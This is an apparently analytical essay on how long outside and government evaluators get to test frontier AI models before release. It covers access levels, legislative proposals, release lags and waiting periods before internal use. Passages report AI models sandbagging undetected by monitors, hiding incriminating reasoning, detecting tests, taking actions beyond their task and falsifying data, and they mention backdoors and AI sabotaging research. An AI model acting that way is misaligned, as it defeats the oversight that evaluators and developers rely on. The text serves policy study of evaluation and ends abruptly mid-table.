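Two documents from 2025 give the time evaluators need as at least 20 business days, or four working weeks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, describes this minimum as appropriate for most systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) and most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, describes the same minimum as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

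In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. The median window of six working days is less than a third of that. GPT-5 came closest, with 17 weekdays from METR's first access to its preliminary results and 20 from first access to the day before release, though it is unclear whether METR kept its access until then. The red teamers for GPT-4o may have had longer, but OpenAI did not publish how long each of them had.

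A window shorter than 20 days does not necessarily break the Code. Charnock and colleagues treat 20 days as a minimum for signatories, but they accept that the Code is open to interpretation, and its phrase "appropriate for most" leaves room for exceptions. AEF-1 allows for exceptions more explicitly, because its figure applies to substantially novel systems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a variant of a model that METR already knew, might reasonably need less time than GPT-5 did.

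A longer window means more work for the developer's staff, who have to supervise the evaluators, answer their questions and protect the model from theft, and it may delay the release. If a developer extended the window from six working days to 20 and none of the extra time overlapped with other work, the release would come almost three weeks later. Opening the window three weeks earlier, during post-training, would avoid most of that delay, but the evaluators would need to repeat some tests on the final version.

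### How time combines with access

Charnock and colleagues separate the time an evaluator has from what the evaluator can do with the model and from what the developer discloses about it, because 20 days of sending prompts is not equivalent to 20 days of examining the model's internal workings.

Outside evaluators' access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the replies, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and can include fine-tuning. With white-box access, the evaluator can also see and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works.

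Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels, which they believe match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the Code:

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer discloses | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, earlier checkpoints and a version without refusals | The system prompt, topics left out of training, and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
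| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see probabilities and classifier responses | Also tool settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Also examine and alter activations and inspect classifiers directly | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

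AL1, the lowest level, requires 20 business days, so most of the documented windows are too short to meet it, whatever else the developer provided. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies. They found that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. But they based the levels on public information, and companies may have given some evaluators more than they disclosed.

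Deeper access can make up for some lost time. Token probabilities, for example, let an evaluator estimate a score on an existing test from fewer runs. But Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators usually need more time to make use of additional access. Activations, for instance, make new kinds of test possible, but someone has to design those tests and learn to interpret the results.

Limited time also restricts how much information an evaluator can use. A developer could hand over hundreds of pages of internal results, but an evaluator with five working days would not have time to read them closely and also test the model. Short statements are more useful in that situation. During one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could use this statement quickly but had to take OpenAI's word for it.

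Some gaps remain however much time or information an evaluator has. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An evaluator limited to prompts would have to guess the trigger, and there are far too many possible prompts to search. Examining the model's activations gives a better chance of finding the backdoor.

Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview suggests that evaluators can miss a lot if they see only prompts and replies. According to Apollo, in 0.8% of cases the model stated in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Anthropic found signs of the same suspicion in the model's activations in 6.5% of cases. The second figure is an estimate because methods for reading activations produce errors. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that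 the evaluators don't need it.

The written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected by the monitors. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring.

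Outside testers still found problems with Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a minority of cases, AISI saw the model pursue actions outside its task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the instructions explicitly stated the limits. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Government testing

Governments already test frontier models, mostly through voluntary agreements. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's agreements with major developers cover national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, and a week with Opus 4.6.

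Government testers have sometimes had deeper access than other outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, the scores those classifiers produced and details of known weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. This helped the testers aim their attacks. But the government testers had no more time with the two Opus models than private evaluators did.

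In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, to set up a more formal system. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures cyber abilities. The order explicitly rules out using its provisions to require licences for new models.

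The framework allows the government up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and public release may come later. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the order's maximum is roughly the minimum considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European Code.

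The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order also sets no deadline for the government to respond to a developer. A developer can plan around a fixed 30-day window more easily than around one that might end with no decision.

That June, the government also intervened outside any fixed window. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Officials later described the security concern as a narrow jailbreak finding, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

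OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. According to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, the company continued testing the safeguards during this preview and released the model generally on 9 July. The preview allowed almost two more weeks of testing before general release, though some customers were already using the model.

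The senators asked the administration in August to explain how it judged models, how long decisions would take and whether independent experts could help. The framework was still secret two months later, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. Without its details, outsiders can't tell how many of the possible 30 days the government uses, or what it tests in that time.

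### The Senate bill for 45 days

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia who co-wrote the letter, wanted to make government testing compulsory. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported on his first bill in July. The bill would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers who failed to comply would face a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

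In September, Warner proposed a different bill with a longer window. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which needs no vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal rules to deal with the growing number of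 different state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

Cruz objected to Warner's bill but said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, publicly supported mandatory testing before deployment. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

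The various standards and proposals are easier to compare in working days:

| Standard or proposal | Status | Time before release | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Commitments for signatories | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | At least 20 |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators' standard | At least 20 business days, often, for novel systems | At least 20 |
| US executive order | Voluntary | Up to 30 days, before release to other partners | Up to about 21 |
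| Warner's July bill | Introduced | At least 21 days | At least about 15 |
| Warner's September bill | Blocked on 29 September 2026 | At least 45 days | At least about 32 |

The September bill would give government testers more than five times the median documented window, though a longer window does little for an agency with too few testers. The two Warner bills also differ in the access they would give. With three weeks of access to the weights, testers could learn things about a model that they would miss in 45 days of prompting, provided the NSA had staff who could use the weights.

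Forty-five days is also long compared with the time between some releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a 45-day window would have taken up about 60% of that time. The window would delay a release much less if the board accepted a checkpoint from before the end of post-training instead of requiring the final version. In either case, the 45 days are counted back from release, so the developer's own researchers could already be using the model while the board tested it.

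## Repairs, approval and the total time to release

Both of Warner's bills count the testing period back from the day a model goes on the market, and that date depends on much more than testing. After the first results, engineers repair faults and finish the safeguards, and testers examine the changed model again. Other staff write the system card and the legal filings, and the company's leaders approve the release. Much of this work can overlap.

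### Repairs and safeguards

When tests show that a model will help with something dangerous, engineers can retrain it or put a classifier around it. If they retrain it, testers have to repeat any test whose result might have changed. If they add a classifier, earlier measurements of the model's abilities still hold, but red-teamers have to attack the model and the classifier together, because customers will use them that way.

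To build a classifier, staff first decide which requests to block. They then collect or generate examples of dangerous and harmless requests, train the classifier on them, and choose a threshold, the score above which it blocks a request. If 100 out of a million requests were dangerous, a classifier that caught 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones would block 99 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more dangerous requests through. To improve both figures, engineers need better examples or a better classifier, which takes much longer than changing the threshold.

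At least part of the work also has to be repeated for a stronger model. If the new model can help more effectively with an attack, each request the classifier misses does more harm, so an error rate that was tolerable for the previous model may be too high.

Developers sometimes discover missing safeguards shortly before release. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei they were worried the model could help someone create a biological weapon if it lacked the right safeguards. That late in the process, little other launch work remains to be done alongside repairs, so almost every extra day of repairs delays the release by a day.

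### Which steps have to wait

A step can start once every step it depends on has finished. The table applies this rule to an invented case in which tests have found a fault and the classifiers are not yet ready. Lengths are in working days, counted from the day the test results arrive.

| Step | Has to wait for | Length | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the fault | Test results | 3 | 3 |
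| Retrain the model | Diagnosis | 7 | 10 |
| Build the classifiers | Nothing further | 15 | 15 |
| Retest the retrained model | Retraining | 5 | 15 |
| Attack the model with its classifiers | Retraining and classifiers | 5 | 20 |
| Finish the system card | Retests and attacks | 2 | 22 |
| Approve the release | System card | 2 | 24 |

The steps would take 39 days if done one after another, but running some of them in parallel cuts the total to 24. Building the classifiers is on the critical path, while retraining has five days of slack, so retraining the model faster would not bring the release forward. Building the classifiers in eight days instead of 15 would save five days, not seven, because the red-teamers would then be waiting for the retrained model.

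A failed test late in the sequence can delay the release substantially. If the red-teamers break the classifiers, and engineers need five days to improve them before a second five-day attack, the release moves from day 24 to day 34. Writers can draft most of the system card in the meantime, but they can't fill in the final results.

Approval can be quick because only a few people decide, and they may have followed the tests all along. It takes longer if they ask for more evidence. One complaint about version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is that it sets no condition a model must meet before release, which leaves more to the judgement of the company's leaders.

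Leaders can also approve a release to a few users first. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, whose limited preview lasted 13 days, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A staged release lets the developer watch real use and keep working on safeguards while few people could misuse the model. It also makes the release date ambiguous, because some customers get the model weeks before others.

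### Legal filings

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a transparency report before or when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one. The report describes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role outside evaluators played.

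SB 53 sets no minimum number of days for testing, and the developer does not need the state's approval. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to check their disclosures. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and Illinois has a similar framework.

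The European rules begin earlier in the cycle. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the developer can often file the notice during training. Signatories to the Code of Practice must also finish a full risk assessment and decide that the remaining risks are acceptable before they put the model on the market. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the date it goes on the market.

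| Filing | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model with systemic risk | EU AI Act | Two weeks after the model reaches the threshold, or the developer learns that it will |
| Model report | EU Code of Practice | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | Before release or at the same time |

A developer can use the extra 15 business days only if it is acting in good faith and supplies the interim report promptly. It can then finish the European paperwork after the release.

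None of these filings requires a developer to hold a finished model for a fixed period. A company that already writes a long system card can reuse much of it, so the reports themselves should add a few days at most. The assessments behind them take longer, especially if the developer gives outside evaluators the 20 business days that the Code describes as appropriate.

### Anthropic's classifier delay

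In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches.

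It took tests to find that out, but more testing time would not have solved the problem. The models were far enough along for Anthropic to plan their launches, which then waited for engineers to improve the classifiers. The classifiers were also the last part to be ready in the invented schedule, where a quicker retest of the model would have saved no time.

The essay also described limits on staff use of one frontier model and a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, which are easy to confuse with the pause in releases. The six weeks apply to pretraining and do not affect the models already on sale, as Rojas (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, although Johnson's headline attaches them to the release of the latest model. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause in general release in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models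 to improve safety*. Amodei tied that pause to a standard the classifiers have to meet and gave no number of weeks, so it cannot go into a table of measured delays.

The pause in releases could also slow work on the next model by diverting staff. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it was moving more than 100 others. Only some of them will work on classifiers, but all of them will be unavailable to build the next model.

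A release delay is easiest to defend when its purpose is to prevent misuse. Even *Beware delaying public deployment*, which opposes most delays, accepts that holding back the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces the danger in the short term. It doubts that the benefit lasts, because defenders also learn from access to the models.

### How long the whole process takes

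GPT-4 is the usual example of a long release lag. OpenAI reportedly finished pretraining it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Those months included post-training, which made the model more useful as well as safer, so the lag from the end of all training was shorter.

The time from training to release can depend heavily on definitions, as it does for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained the model nine to 12 months earlier, or between about January and April 2024. Anthropic released one version in June 2024 and an updated one in October. The lag was two to five months if he meant the first version and six to nine months if he meant the second. He also did not specify whether "training" included post-training.

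For most later models, developers have not published the date on which training ended. The best public substitute is the first date on which someone is known to have had a working version:

| Model | First known date | Release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR received a checkpoint on 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI began testing on 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
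| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo received a checkpoint on 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff could use it from 24 February 2026 | To partners only, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |

These figures could overestimate or underestimate release lag. If Anthropic was still training Opus 4.6 when Apollo received the first checkpoint, the lag from the end of training was less than 12 days, but if training had ended a month before then, the lag was longer. The table therefore can't establish that release lags have shrunk since GPT-4.

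The last row also has more than one possible end date. Partners received Mythos Preview after six weeks, but *Beware delaying public deployment* counted four months of waiting in late June, because the general public still could not use the model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to everyone earlier that month, about 15 weeks after staff first used Mythos Preview. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, and a LessWrong commenter replying to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) infers from data Anthropic published in December that Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview came from the same pretraining run. If the commenter is right, the public got a product of that run after 15 weeks.

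### The gap between internal and public models

Another way to study the lag is to compare the best model inside a company with the best one that customers can use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made such a comparison possible for one developer. To find out how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data.

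METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

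METR's chart includes unreleased models, labeled, for example, "Model 4", and dates them by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could reach that conclusion. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart several ways and found that a jump followed by a more moderate acceleration, to about 1.6 times the earlier rate, also fits well.

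In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to calculate the daily gap between internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 when accounting for the period in June when the public lost access to Fable 5.

To turn points into time, divide the gap by the rate of progress:

lag in years ≈ gap in points / points gained per year

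dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is about 0.17 years, or nine weeks. The result depends heavily on the rate. If progress had continued at the earlier pace, which would be about 15 points a year if METR's factor of 1.9 is right, a gap of 5 points would represent about 17 weeks.

By the same formula, the gap can widen even if companies release their models as promptly as before. A nine-week lag puts the public's model about 2.6 points below the best one when scores rise by 15 points a year, and about 5 points below when they rise by 29.

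Individual gaps vary considerably around Brinton's average. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and that their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay takes each pair to be different checkpoints of one pretrained model. In early December, Lifland pointed out a larger gap between an internal model mentioned in an Anthropic post, which scored 186.3, and the best public model, Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. The 6.9-point difference equals about 12 weeks at the recent rate of progress, and Lifland compares it to the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

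The nine weeks are an estimate of how far the public lags behind internal models, not of how long any particular model waited. An internal model may never go on sale, and one that does may have changed by then. The estimate also rests on a few data points from one company. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw performance data for the unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

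### What else fills the lag

Safety testing accounts for only part of these weeks, and outsiders usually can't tell how large a part. The government caused some of the gap in June. *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Olang', 2026) reports that the order that took the two models offline arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The difference between Brinton's two averages, 0.4 points, equals about five days of progress at the recent rate, none of which comes from the company's own testing.

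A developer needs far fewer chips to run a model for its own staff than for millions of customers. A company short of chips might therefore keep a large model internal until more arrive, or spend weeks making a smaller version that costs less to run. Any safety tests it ran during that time would add nothing to the lag.

Developers also have reasons to keep a strong model secret. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that once a model is public, competitors can use it in their own research or train their models on its output. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report, saying the information could speed up other developers. A company that benefits from the secrecy might describe the whole delay as caution, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

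Commercial timing can lengthen or shorten the lag. A developer might wait for a planned launch event or until an older product stops selling well, or it might hurry because a rival is about to release something better. Bloomberg Businessweek describes Anthropic as racing to keep up with competitors when its safety staff raised their concerns about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Investors do not always react badly to a delay. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the morning of Amodei's essay, though he also announced several other things in it that may have influenced investors.

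To separate these causes, an outsider would need to know when training ended, when each test and repair finished, and when the model was ready to go on sale. System cards give some of the testing dates but rarely the others. A release lag of nine weeks could therefore include eight weeks of safety work, or two weeks of safety work and a long wait for chips.

Brinton proposes a rule that would allow developers to use only publicly released models in their own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* also favours release before internal research use for models that are close to automating AI research. Under Brinton's rule, the causes of release lag would matter much more, because every week of lag would hold back work on the next model, including weeks spent on marketing or waiting for chips. Developers would have a strong reason to release sooner and to hurry work on their safeguards.

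## Testing before a model is used inside the company

Requiring a test before a developer's own staff can use a model slows research directly, whereas Brinton's rule would slow it indirectly, by tying it to the release date.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and has 30 days of tests to run. If the tests are required only before public release, researchers can start using the model on 1 March. If they are required before staff use, researchers have to keep using the previous model until the tests are done, and any work the new model would have sped up takes longer.

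### What developers do now

Under the three-stage scheme that OpenAI published in November 2026, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal deployment, when staff can use it, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments (sandboxes). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. Protection against misuse at scale belongs to the public release stage, so work on it can continue while staff use the model. The alignment tests are more likely to delay research than this work is.

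A review also differs from a fixed waiting period because it ends when the reviewers are satisfied. Researchers may wait only a few days if the evidence is good, but they can't know in advance how long the review will take.

OpenAI wants safety documentation even earlier, during reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, as an ideal to work towards. It concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

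Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide staff use could have delayed its researchers by at most a day. The company later went further and delayed the full internal deployment of another frontier model, as Amodei disclosed in his November essay. Some staff can still have access during such a delay, in which case research slows less than under a complete ban.

### Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay

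*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will use the delay of its next model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. No particular incident led to the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

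Pretraining for the new model is due to start in January. The model will then need weeks or months of training, followed by tests, before anyone can buy it. A reader who saw only Constantin's headline might wrongly expect the model itself in January.

Delaying pretraining, unlike delaying staff use, lets researchers keep using their best model and running experiments, so research continues at full speed. The next model arrives up to six weeks later, but it may be better because a run that starts in January can include what researchers learned in December.

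### Proposals for a fixed wait

Amodei's essay also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could later lengthen the period substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

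The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He notes that companies have for years used AI for more ordinary parts of this work, such as making chips more efficient at calculation and writing code to filter training data. A law that banned some of these tasks and allowed others would need a long list of definitions. The waiting period avoids much of that difficulty by letting older models do all of the tasks and temporarily barring the newest one.

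Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment, and the wait could grow over time (see also The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

annawang, writing in a personal capacity almost three weeks before Amodei's essay, worked out how such a rule might operate. The developer would compute a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and file it with an auditor. The checkpoint could then be used only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The reason for the increase is that some problems of more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear when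 many copies work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when a model has a memory.

The longest of these waits comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They argue that this would slow progress and also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself instead of to people.

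| Proposal | Length | Clock starts | What it blocks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline for a law | 60 to 90 days at first | Not fixed in the passage; Gould and Bostock take it to be the end of training | Use of the new model to make future frontier models more capable | Other uses, and models without significantly greater capabilities |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | End of training | Research aimed at making future models more capable | Other uses, including safety research |
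| annawang's rule | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Filing of the checkpoint's hash | All internal use except safety testing | Further training of the same weights, models below a capability floor, and emergencies |
| AI Futures Project | Perhaps 9 months | End of training | Use in AI research | Older models, and other uses of new ones |

The end of training is hard to date because post-training can continue in small rounds for months. A developer could declare a model finished and keep changing it during the testing period. A hash of the weights reveals this, since changing even one weight changes the hash. It also lets the auditor check which version staff are using without holding a copy of the weights.

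Under annawang's rule, the developer can file checkpoints throughout training, so waiting and training overlap. Suppose the wait is ten days and the developer files one checkpoint on day 50 and the final one on day 57, when training ends. Staff can use the first from day 60 and the final one from day 67. In the week between, they have a model with one week less training than the final version, and it may be nearly as good.

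Repairs are more awkward because a repaired model has new weights and a new hash, so the 90-day wait starts again. If testers find a fault on day 80, the company might prefer to wait ten more days and use the faulty version. annawang allows an auditor to approve one named checkpoint for early use in an emergency, such as when a patched model is needed to counter one that is already causing damage, but this would not cover routine repairs. annawang also mentions starting the wait from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the final one. This would help, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar.

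The rules must also define which models they cover. annawang's version compares each new checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new wait. If a rule applied only to models significantly better than their immediate predecessor, a developer could make ten small improvements and never have to wait. A developer that wrongly said a model was exempt would face a penalty.

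*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes between a lag that applies only inside the company and a "uniform" one that also covers external deployment. An internal-only lag of nine months could reverse the present gap between internal and public models, because customers, possibly including rival developers, could have a model long before its own developer could use it for research.

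They also describe two variations on the lag. In the first, a company could use any model no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier, including a new model that was safer or cheaper. In the second, a freeze, no model above a set level of capability could be used for AI research, however old it was.

A company can run tests during a fixed wait without further delaying internal use. If researchers can't use a model for 60 days, finishing the tests in 20 days instead of 40 doesn't let them start sooner. Amodei's outline would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training or internally deploying a frontier model, and the company could do much of the deployment assessment during the wait. His 60 days contain about 43 working days, more than twice the European Code's minimum of 20. Anthropic's 14 days contain ten working days, which matches METR's time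 with Mythos 5.1 but is half the Code's minimum.

### What one wait costs

How much research a company loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much the model speeds up research. Let m be the speed of research with a given model, relative to the same staff working without AI. At m = 2, the company does in one month what would take two months without AI. Suppose the old model gives a speed of m₁ and the new one m₂, and the company has to wait for a time L before using the new one.

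During the wait, the company does m₁ × L of research when it could have done m₂ × L, so it falls behind by (m₂ − m₁) × L. After the wait it catches up at the new speed, which means dividing the shortfall by m₂:

delay per generation = (m₂ − m₁) × L / m₂ = L × (1 − m₁/m₂)

If a company waits two months to use a model that would raise its research speed from 2 to 3, it does four months' worth of research during the wait instead of six. At the new speed, the missing two months' worth takes two thirds of a month, so the next model arrives about 20 days late.

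The delay is always shorter than the wait, because work continues with the old model. For a given wait, the delay depends only on the ratio of the speeds with the old and new models, so an increase from 10 to 15 causes the same delay as an increase from 2 to 3.

| Research speed, old to new | Delay from 14 days | Delay from 60 days | Delay from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.3 | 1 day | 5 days | 7 days |
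| 2 to 3 | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 to 4 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2 to 10 | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

Knowing which row applies requires measured values of m for successive models, which are hard to obtain. A rough guess is possible from METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If AI caused all of that increase, and five successive models contributed equally, each would have multiplied research speed by about 1.14. A 14-day wait would then delay the next model by less than two days, and a 60-day wait by about a week. But benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of research speed, and a single strong model could have contributed most of the increase.

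The formula also works for partial access. If half of the research can use the new model during the two-month wait, the average speed in that period is 2.5 instead of 2, and the delay falls from 20 days to 10. This is one reason to delay only full internal deployment, although doing so exposes the researchers with early access to any faults the tests have not yet found.

A better model doesn't speed up all work. If the next pretraining run is already under way and will take two months whatever tools the staff have, a wait that falls entirely within that run may slow development only a little. The speeds in the formula must therefore cover all the work on the critical path, including the parts AI can't accelerate.

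### When the next model arrives before the wait ends

The formula holds only if a generation lasts longer than the wait. Otherwise, the company finishes the next model before it is allowed to use the current one for research.

Suppose each generation needs research that would take three months without AI. The old model speeds up research by a factor of 2 and the new one by a factor of 3, so the research takes one and a half months with the old model or one month with the new one. If the company must wait two months before using the new model, it builds the whole next model with the old one and finishes half a month late. The formula gives a delay of 0.67 months, which is too high because the last half month of the wait comes after the next model is finished.

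Those two weeks then slow the following generation. The next table continues the example, assuming that each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did. Times are in months after the completion of model A.

| Model | Research speed it allows | Finished with no wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
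| C | 6.75 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| D | 10.1 | 2.11 | 3.61 | 1.50 |
| E | 15.2 | 2.41 | 4.28 | 1.87 |

If the company has to wait before using each new model, it builds model E with model B instead of model D, because C and D are still too new to use. It falls further and further behind the schedule it would have followed without the wait.

Without a wait, each generation in the example takes two thirds as long as the last, and the company would finish every later model before the end of the third month. Real development could not go that fast, since chips need time to train a model and later improvements may be harder to find. But the example shows the kind of acceleration Amodei hopes to prevent. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from speeding up out of control. With a two-month wait, no model can speed up research until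 two months after it is finished, however quickly the company built it.

### What the simulations predict

Several estimates use the AI Futures Project's simulation of a takeoff, a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. Gould and Bostock added waiting periods to the latest version and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

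Lifland gives median delays for two earlier milestones. One is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which the group defines as a system that fully automates AI research. The other is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
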